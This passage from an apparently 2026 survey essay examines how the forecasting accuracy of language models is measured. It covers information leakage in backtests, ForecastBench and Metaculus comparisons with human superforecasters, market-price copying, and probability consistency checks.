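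The errors also vary between questions. Bosse and colleagues found that their agents struggled with obscure events that newspapers rarely report. For example, the agents got a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list wrong because they treated a lack of search results as evidence that nothing had happened. On questions like this, a forecaster that leans towards "no" can gain from the agents' mistakes, and a single correction for the whole question set would not remove that advantage.

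## Backtests on questions already resolved

A new language model's forecasts about the next six months take six months to score, and by then its developer may have replaced the model. Researchers therefore often use backtests. They pick a past date, ask the model about events after it, and try to restrict the model to information from before it. Because the outcomes are already known, researchers can score the forecasts within hours.

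These scores measure forecasting only if no information from after the forecast date reaches the model. In May 2025, Paleka and colleagues showed that such information can get in through the questions themselves, search results and the model's training, a problem called leakage. Researchers have since measured how much some of these routes inflate scores.

### Questions that give away their answers

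A backtest uses only questions that have already been resolved, which can give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visit from a time traveller. If someone from 2035 asks whether we will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade the reply, the answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know that it was no. Similarly, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a fair question in 2021, but she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a backtest run in 2025 could include it only if the answer was no.

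A dataset that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024 contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could only have resolved that early if the answer was yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions could be answered without forecasting for this reason. In another dataset, of questions resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. If a model scores 0 on that 10% and 0.20 on the rest, its average Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.18. That improvement is twice the gap between the two forecasters in the earlier example, which took about 660 questions to detect.

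The remedy is to keep only questions that researchers could have resolved by now, whatever the answer. This removes most questions with distant deadlines.

Questions written afterwards from news reports have a different flaw. Their answers tend to be "yes", because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a model that recognises the style can guess "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective.

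They also trained a small language model from 2021 on part of the dataset and tested it on later questions without giving it any news, and it reached about 80% accuracy. They report this figure in the main text for yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%, and in the appendix for questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. On human-written questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the same method reached only 55% and 59%.

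Some researchers balance the answers by adding altered copies of each question that have the opposite answer, but the questions remain too specific. Editing out clues also matters for training questions. Chandak and colleagues, who built OpenForecaster, found that leaving the clues in made their model worse at forecasting.

### Search results from after the forecast date

Most forecasting systems can search the web for recent news. In a backtest, researchers usually tell the search engine to return only pages dated before the forecast date, but search engines often get the dates wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize.

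In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return information from after the cutoff date. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, searched Google for pages dated before each question opened, and had a language model rate the 38,879 results for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The model's ratings matched human ratings on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most disagreements were small.

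The later information reached the pages in several ways:

- A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, which helped answer a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024.
- A 2016 article on the same subject had a box of related stories beside it, including one about a launch in December 2023.
- A page marked as last updated in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
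- A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could infer that none had started by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues then tested the effect on 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned the answer. The forecasting model had a Brier score of 0.24 both without any pages and with only clean ones, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. With the pages that contained major clues or the answer, its score improved to 0.11. The gap would be smaller on ordinary questions, because these 93 were chosen for having a severe leak.

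Researchers can add a second filter that reads each result and removes any containing later information. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods on the same 300 questions. Its second filter was a language model that received the search results but not the question or its answer. The table shows the scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Model | No search | Date limit and second filter | Date limit only |
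|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 56.1 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 73.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 60.8 | 73.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 58.9 | 72.0 |

Removing the second filter raised the scores by 13 to 16 points. In the main test, where every model had both filters, only 11 points separated the best of 27 model configurations from the worst. The choice of filter can therefore affect a score more than the choice of model. The second filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and some of the difference in scores comes from legitimate material it discarded, such as published schedules and speculation, rather than from leakage. A separate audit of 10,000 results that had passed both filters found later facts in 1.37% of them.

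Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, looked for leaks in the models' explanations instead. They split each explanation into individual claims, determined when each claim first became public, and estimated how much it had moved the forecast. They also used questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models, so the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. With search limited only by date, claims from after the forecast date still accounted for 17% to 19% of the total influence. Checking every claim and making the model replace the leaked ones cut this to between 3% and 4%, but it requires several extra rounds of searching and writing for each forecast.

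The order of search results can reveal to the model what later became important, even if every page is old, and no filter that reads pages one at a time can correct this. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020, the results included an article on the mechanics of the Electoral College, which became relevant to that date only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Results for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. A simple keyword search avoids this problem because it uses no knowledge of later events, but it may find less useful pages.

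### Frozen archives

A safer source is an archive of pages saved at the time and unchanged since. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) used 7.36 million news articles from 141 sources and released them day by day as the model worked through January to March 2026. They chose an archive because they had found faults in the date limits of commercial search services such as Brave. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls Brave "quite reliable" but reports that Brave's results still needed a second filter.

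A news archive used for backtesting can be incomplete. Chandak and colleagues note that Reuters and the Associated Press block the crawler that supplies theirs. As a precaution, they also gave their model no articles from the month before each question resolved. This protects against articles with slightly wrong dates but also withholds the most recent legitimate news.

In *Hindcast* (July 2026), Ye, Dineen and colleagues tested whether search still helps a model when the results contain nothing from after the forecast date. They took 216 resolved questions from the betting platform Polymarket and built an archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments, which returned only items created before each question's forecast date. Nine models forecast each question with and without the archive, and it improved the Brier scores of eight of them. The largest relative improvement was from 0.234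 to 0.179. In the test by El Lahib and colleagues, pages free of later information had made no difference, so the value of such pages seems to depend on the questions and the archive.

*Hindcast* probably overstates how much the archive improves forecasts, because Ye and colleagues used the outcomes to choose the questions. They had a language model search the archive for evidence on both sides of each question, and kept only questions where the evidence strongly supported the correct answer. A forecaster that simply believed what it read on Reddit would do well on such a set. Still, the archive made forecasts worse on some subjects. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved "no". Models without the archive usually predicted "no", while models with it often treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence for "yes". Ye and colleagues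 did not run the same questions with ordinary web search, so their results don't show how much leakage inflates a score.

### What the model remembers from training

Even with a perfect archive, a model's training data may include the outcome. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training data is supposed to end, to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the data contains nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024, and the model's responses denied any knowledge of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly stated that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met on 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October.

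A researcher can leave a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, or use only questions that resolved after the model's release, when its weights no longer change. Chandak and colleagues used the release date. Both precautions leave fewer questions, and even using the release date fails if the developer later adds recent facts to the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation.

Researchers can also test directly whether a model knows about events after its training cutoff. The forecasting company FutureSearch suggests turning off web access and asking Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which has a cutoff of July 2025, who won New York's mayoral election that November. A correct answer would be a warning sign, but the GPT-4o example shows that a model's denial that it knows proves little. In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) use a statistical probe that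 doesn't rely on the model's own account. They estimate how likely each text is to have appeared in the training data, then check whether the model forecasts better from texts it has probably seen, in which case memory is probably helping.

Telling a model to ignore events after a certain date does not fully stop it from using information about them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models did better on events from before their cutoffs than on events after them, and the instruction removed only 48% of this advantage. The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of that year, had a better Brier score (0.136) than GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September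 (0.204). On questions that neither could have seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether it used facts from after the forecast date. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning wrote explanations that were free of later facts 98.8% of the time, yet they kept a larger advantage on old events than other models did. Training a model to ignore later facts works better than asking it to, but some leakage remains. *TEMPO* (2026) reports that training reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

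### How much memory inflates a score

Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a score considerably. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a shift in the forecast towards what happened. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is 75% of the way to a perfect score of 0. In general, a shift of w, where 0 is no memory and 1 is full memory, multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)².

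In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's text also included documents revealing the outcomes of forecasting questions. These documents appeared between 0 and 64 times for each of 988 questions. Scores were not inflated on questions with no such documents. One document improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The improvement was greatest on the questions that the other copy got most wrong, so backtests on surprising events, which people would most like to see forecast, are especially vulnerable to leaks.

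Measuring the effect in a finished model is much harder. The usual check compares scores on events before and after the model's cutoff. But a model also has legitimate knowledge of the period around its cutoff, and this knowledge is less useful for later events. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four of the five did significantly better on the older of these questions, so the check would have wrongly indicated that they remembered outcomes they could not have seen. Zhang and Stadie also prove that no number of questions is enough to separate memory from legitimate knowledge using only scores and outcomes.

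To tell whether knowledge of the outcomes has inflated a model's scores, a researcher needs an outside reference, such as an abrupt change in scores at the cutoff or a comparable model that hasn't seen the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made before the events, and found that its advantage dropped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. A comparison with models from other developers showed a smaller drop of 0.034, which could have been chance. That comparison also showed no significant drop for three other leading models, but it could have missed inflation of 0.05 or more, which is often larger than the gap between good forecasters.

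### A system that combines the remedies

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABench, a backtest meant to close all these routes. Its 287 questions have a forecast date of 1 July 2026.

1. A language model finds events from calendars and news published before the forecast date. For regular statistics, a fixed rule sets the threshold. One question asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. The rest are about one-off events, and some come from Polymarket.
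2. Half of each set of search results comes from a frozen archive of 20 million saved news pages and old versions of Wikipedia articles, ranked by a method that uses only text from before the forecast date.
3. The other half comes from the live web. A language model reads each page without seeing the question or the answer, and withholds the whole page if it contains later information or its date is unclear.

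The third step withholds some legitimate pages. In the tests that used only web search, the reviewing model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. When Wang and colleagues had it re-examine 3,087 of all these pages with more effort, it found later information in 14 that it had first let through.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge lapses in the question set, including some questions written with the outcomes visible. Most of the models came out after 1 July, so they may have seen the outcomes. Without search, the best model scored only 55 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorised many outcomes, but it doesn't rule out the partial memories that Zhang and Stadie describe.

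Search improved all eight models tested. The best scored 57 to 58, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.18. On the 54 questions matched to Polymarket, the leading models did about as well as the market price, but that is too few questions to distinguish forecasters of similar skill.

### Why backtests can't reach ten years ahead

To backtest a ten-year forecast, a researcher would have to set the forecast date in 2016 or earlier. Current models were trained on text about the years since then. A frozen archive doesn't help, because the knowledge is in the model itself, and telling the model to ignore it removes only about half the advantage. A researcher could train a new model solely on text from before 2016, but Zhang and Stadie point out that a model this outdated can't substitute for a current one. A model with a 2021 cutoff could be tested on five-year questions now, but its score would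 be weak evidence of how well its successors forecast.

A clean backtest has to fit between a model's cutoff and the present. Paleka and colleagues show that this period is shrinking, because developers release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. The questions in *FutureSim* covered about three months. In *Hindcast*, the median gap between the forecast date and the close of the market was 23 days. A model that forecasts well over such short periods may not do so over longer ones, where small errors have time to grow and more of the causes have yet to appear when the forecast is made. If developers start updating their models continuously, the usable period could disappear.

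### New kinds of events

A clean backtest can show that a model, with a particular search tool, beat a baseline on certain kinds of questions during a certain period. How far the result extends depends partly on the questions. Paleka and colleagues examined 6,402 questions in the benchmark ForecastBench and found that 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. A model can do well on such questions by learning how a familiar statistic usually moves.

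Reusing a backtest also weakens it, because a developer who runs the same questions after every change will gradually fit the system to them. To guard against this, Chandak and colleagues looked at their test results only at the end and took the test questions from different newspapers than the training questions. Training on past events can also leak information between questions, because a model that has learned who won an election can infer who won the primaries. Sorting the training questions by date prevents this leak, but it mainly teaches the model to forecast a short way ahead.

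Forecasts of unprecedented events are the hardest to test because such events have no base rate and people may have written little about them beforehand. Ye and colleagues excluded questions with thin coverage, and the calendar questions in FABench concern monthly or quarterly releases. A backtest might include one surprise, such as the start of a pandemic, but it would affect many answers at once, so together they would count as little more than a single observation.

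## Live tests on questions still open

A live test avoids most of the leaks that affect backtests, because nobody knows the outcomes when the forecasters answer. The organisers publish questions with resolution criteria and a deadline, lock the submitted probabilities, and wait for the outcomes.

Scoring only the questions that have resolved so far can bias a live test, as it can a backtest, because a question such as "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. *ForecastBench* (2025) describes a design that avoids this bias by scoring open market questions against the crowd's forecast until they resolve.

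### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known live comparison of language models with superforecasters, people selected for sustained top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe its design as of October 2025. Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions of two kinds:

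- Software generates 250 dataset questions from templates and regularly updated sources, such as economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia and a database of armed conflicts. One asked whether the Philippines would have more riots in a particular 30-day period than in an average 30 days of the previous year.
- The other 250 are market questions from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and RAND. One asked whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025.

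The institute keeps two main leaderboards. The baseline board ranks models that receive a standard prompt and no outside help. On the tournament board, entrants may add web search, further training or combinations of models. These entrants also receive each market question's price from the day the institute compiled the questions, usually ten days before forecasts are due. A new entry joins a leaderboard only after 50 days, because the institute found it needs about that long to estimate accuracy reliably. The overall score gives the two kinds of question equal weight.

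Since March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has reported scores as a Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. They called the index strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. A reader pointed out that it isn't, and the institute agreed. On a single question, a forecaster who believes 70% would get the best expected index by announcing 100%. The error doesn't affect the rankings, because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting them, and the conversion keeps them in the same order.

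### Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions

Entries submitted a year apart answer different questions, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. For market questions on the tournament board, the institute subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) sets out the calculation from the benchmark's public code. In the invented example below, forecasters X and Y answer two questions each.

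| Forecaster | Market price | Forecast | Outcome | Forecaster's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.0025 | +0.0075 |
| X | 90% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.01 | +0.03 |
| Y | 50% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| Y | 40% | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |

Y ranks above X when each is compared with the market. Y did better than the market on both of its questions, with a Brier score 0.08 lower on average, while X did worse on both, with a score 0.019 higher on average. X's own average Brier score is better (0.025 against Y's 0.125) only because its questions were easier.

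Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. Suppose forecaster X averages 0.06 on one set of questions and forecaster Y averages 0.13 on another. A third forecaster who answered both sets averaged 0.05 on X's and 0.15 on Y's, which suggests that Y's set was harder by 0.10. Subtracting 0.10 from Y's score gives 0.03, which is better than X's 0.06. The institute actually uses a two-way fixed effects model, which makes this adjustment for all forecasters and questions at once.

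This method can go wrong if the linking forecaster changes. A language model's knowledge goes out of date, which may make later questions look harder than they are and give newer models too much credit. To limit this, the institute leaves models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. In the institute's simulations, which Dominus cites, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the ordinary Brier score.

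### The parity finding

In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In spring 2026, superforecasters still led by 70.6 to 67.9 on the Brier Index, where higher is better, and Kučinskas and colleagues moved the projected date to May 2027.

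The models caught up sooner than either central estimate. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning to produce the final probability.

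The institute tested each system against the assumption that it was exactly as accurate as superforecasters. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. It was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, because a small sample can hide a real difference. By August 2026, only 57 of the market questions answered by superforecasters had resolved. According to Dominus, the superforecasters beat the market price on these questions by an average of 0.017, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. With so few questions, a test could easily miss a gap of 0.01 between superforecasters and an AI system, even though that gap would represent more than half a year of progress at the rate Bastani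 and colleagues estimated.

The institute listed similar caveats. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical link between those predictions and current models becomes less reliable with time. The results may change as more questions resolve, and the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them.

Superforecasters still ranked first overall on 6 July, with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod (2026), a company that has submitted its own model to the benchmark. Cassi had passed them on market questions a week earlier, and on 11 August it led them on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it does not appear to have published results by early December.

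### What the critics say

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to governments and businesses, has been the main critic. It has a commercial interest in the answer, but anyone can check most of its objections against the benchmark's design.

Good Judgment first objects to the human baseline. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone with little updating. The company's usual service has them work in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that an average of about eight people answered each question, under severe time pressure, while even the company's most basic service uses at least 16. The July finding is therefore about the median of a small group of individuals, and a well-run team might still do better.

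The difference in questions may matter less than the critics suggest, at least for market questions. The subtraction favours forecasters with harder questions, because the average forecaster does better relative to the market when the market is uncertain. Dominus estimated that correcting for this would improve the superforecasters' advantage by only 0.0006. A change in the markets' accuracy would be harder to correct for. The superforecasters' advantage is measured against prices from 2024 and Cassi's against prices from 2026, so the comparison understates Cassi's skill if markets have become more accurate since 2024 and overstates it if they have become less accurate.

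The second objection is that when a benchmark has many entries, one will eventually lead by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters raised this objection in a survey by the institute. If 20 systems were exactly as good as superforecasters and their luck were independent, the chance that at least one would look significantly better at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real chance is lower because the systems answer many of the same questions and often use the same underlying models.

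Good Judgment gives an example of a lucky streak from a preliminary leaderboard that scores only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind entries ranked above superforecasters there in March 2026, but only one still did by mid-April. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. Luck is a less convincing explanation for so many, but all 17 are compared with the same estimate of the superforecasters' accuracy, so an error in that estimate would affect every comparison.

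The third objection is that dataset questions reward looking up data. A model can retrieve a long series of inflation figures and calculate how often they rise over a month, which is tedious for a person with many questions to answer. The templates and sources are now also public, so developers can practise on them, whereas the superforecasters saw the questions for the first time in 2024. The institute agrees that models may have an advantage on dataset questions and considers market questions, which often concern one-off events, a better test in some ways. Good Judgment replies that many market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are similar to dataset questions.

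### Copying the market price

In October 2025, the institute itself reported a further problem with market questions, which is that a model can rank highly while staying close to the market prices in its prompt. GPT-4.5 ranked first among language models on these questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point.

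Copying the market price works because market prices are usually accurate. Suppose an event has a true chance of 80% and the market price is 70%. A model that repeats the price has an expected Brier score of 0.17. Another model, which hasn't seen the price, estimates 60% from the evidence and has an expected score of 0.20. The copied forecast scores better, even though it adds no information to the price. To add information, a forecast must be closer to 80% than the price is, which would give it an expected score below 0.17.

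The institute's market score can show whether a forecaster has copied the market price, because it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. A forecaster who submitted the price from the due date would have an adjusted score of exactly 0. To produce the published index, the institute adds back the market's average Brier score over all the questions, which was 0.077 in August 2026, and applies the formula (1 − √score) × 100. A forecaster who copied the due-date price would therefore get an index score of 72.3.

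But the entrants' prompts contain an older price, which is about 0.008 less accurate on average. Dominus calculates that someone who copied it would earn 70.9.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | Brier score relative to the due-date price | Market index |
|---|---|---|
| Copier of the price in the prompt | +0.008 | 70.9 |
| Copier of the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
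| Cassi | −0.022 | 76.6 |

Three-quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries scored 70.9 or lower. The institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below what they would have scored by repeating the price.

Dominus then tested 527 forecasters individually. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Dominus says the 442 lost to the price they were shown, but the calculation uses the price on the due date, so some of them may have beaten the earlier price they saw. Without the correction, two forecasters clearly beat the market: Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two deserve a separate test because the institute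 and Good Judgment had singled them out before the analysis.

A forecaster can land close to the market price without copying it. Half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would often give nearly the same answer. Superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". Forecasts that are more accurate than the price are better evidence of skill, even if the forecaster started from the price, because copying alone can't produce them. But the added accuracy may come from correcting a consistent bias in the market, as with the method in Foster and Hart's *Calibeating*, rather than from knowing more about the events.

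Published index values can also be compared only with others from the same date. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their advantage over the market had not changed. It fell because the institute adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions to everyone's score, and that average had risen.

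A forecast can score worse than the market price and still add information to it. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, tested for this by measuring how much better a statistical model predicts outcomes from the price and the forecast together than from the price alone. Across 25 rounds, adding a language model's forecast improved the logarithmic score by about 0.001 per question, while adding a superforecaster's improved it by about 0.09. Over 100 questions, these gains correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.1 and 8,000.

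The human figure comes from only 23 people and one round. The figure for language models comes mostly from standard models with simple prompts, so it doesn't show that specialised systems such as Cassi's add nothing. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself, found a somewhat larger gain for submitted systems that do their own research but considers the result fragile.

### Metaculus's contests between bots and professionals

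Metaculus avoids some of these problems by recruiting human forecasters for the same questions as the AI systems, which it calls bots. Metaculus describes the procedure it used in spring 2026:

1. A team of ten professionals, chosen for their records and their clear explanations, had three days to forecast each of 99 questions. They could see each other's forecasts and discuss them.
2. The bots answered during the last hour and a half of that period. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them, so they couldn't copy.
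3. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on 198 other questions. A bot that was merely lucky in qualifying would therefore gain no advantage in the comparison itself.
4. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams. If an event happened, the bots' score was 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the probability from the bots and h is the probability from the humans.

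A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means the humans did better. The table gives the average per question for each season in which Metaculus made the comparison. The summer interval is a rough calculation from the published p-value.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
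| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the humans did, for example 57% instead of 70%. By summer 2026 this gap had shrunk to about 0.3%. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the gap, so the result is consistent with a tie or a modest lead for either side.

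The summer result applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.1 against the professionals, so someone who picks a forecasting bot at random shouldn't expect professional accuracy. Professionals also took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

Bots have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to everyone. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Two weeks earlier, de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted bots in five of the top ten places. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but in 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. First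 place in a single contest is weaker evidence than the comparison of teams, since it can depend on luck or risky forecasts.

Together, the two programmes' results make it unlikely that the best AI systems are still far behind top human forecasters on questions of this kind. The programmes use different questions and different human forecasters, and the weaknesses of ForecastBench's 2024 baseline don't affect Metaculus's results. But both records consist mainly of short-range questions. Metaculus's spring questions resolved within about five months. ForecastBench includes questions with horizons of up to ten years, but most of its resolved questions had short horizons.

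Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026 after conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's experts expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, and they were working on an experiment to measure the gap.

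## Checking a forecaster's answers against one another

No one can grade a forecast about 2036 until 2036, but a reader can learn something about it now by asking the model related questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a language model gives candidate A a 70% chance of winning an election and, in a separate conversation, a 40% chance of not winning. The two should add up to 100%, but they add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong by five percentage points or more, whatever A's true chance is.

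A consistency check compares a forecaster's answers with one another. Researchers can use it without knowing the outcome, so it works for forecasts about next week or the next century. The evidence is mixed on how much they can learn from it about accuracy.

### The main checks

The most widely used set of checks comes from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which turns ten rules of probability into tests. The table shows six of the rules, each with invented answers that break it.

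| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | A wins: 70%. A doesn't win: 40% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question get the same answer | "A wins": 70%. "A defeats B": 60% |
| Implication | An event can't be more probable than one that it implies | A wins by at least 1 point: 40%. By at least 5 points: 50% |
| And/or | P(X) + P(Y) = P(both) + P(at least one) | A wins: 70%. Turnout rises: 50%. Both: 30%. At least one: 80% |
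| Conditional | P(X) × P(Y if X) = P(both) | A wins: 70%. Taxes rise if A wins: 50%. Both: 20%, though 70% × 50% is 35% |
| Expected evidence | P(X) is the average of P(X if Y) and P(X if not Y), weighted by the chances of Y and not Y | A wins: 70%. If turnout rises: 80%. If it doesn't: 40%. Turnout rises: 50%, which makes the average 60% |

The other four are variants, such as a chain of two conditional probabilities. A failed check shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

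### Measuring inconsistency as a betting profit

Probabilities that should add up to 100% are further off at 110% than at 101%, so researchers need a measure of how inconsistent a set of answers is. The usual measures build on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. He proved that someone can bet against a forecaster and profit whatever happens if and only if the forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

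Paleka and colleagues treat the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices in an automated betting market. A trader who moves an event's price from p to r gains ln r − ln p if the event happens, and ln(1 − r) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. For negation, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The forecaster gives an event the probability p and its opposite the probability q.
2. The trader moves these prices to r and 1 − r, which add up to 1.
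3. The trader's total gain is 2 ln r − ln(p(1 − q)) if the event happens, and 2 ln(1 − r) − ln((1 − p)q) if it doesn't.
4. The guaranteed profit is highest when these two gains are equal. It is then −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.6, the square roots are √0.20 ≈ 0.447 and √0.30 ≈ 0.548. They add up to about 0.995, which gives a profit of about 0.01. The trader earns it by moving the prices to about 45% and 55%.

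Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is 0.01 or more. Answers of 50% and 51% give a profit of 0.0001, so small random differences between replies don't count as failures. A gap of the same size gives a larger profit when the answers are near 0% or 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% add up to ten points less than 100%, and they give a profit of 0.057, more than five times the threshold.

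### Consistency and accuracy across models

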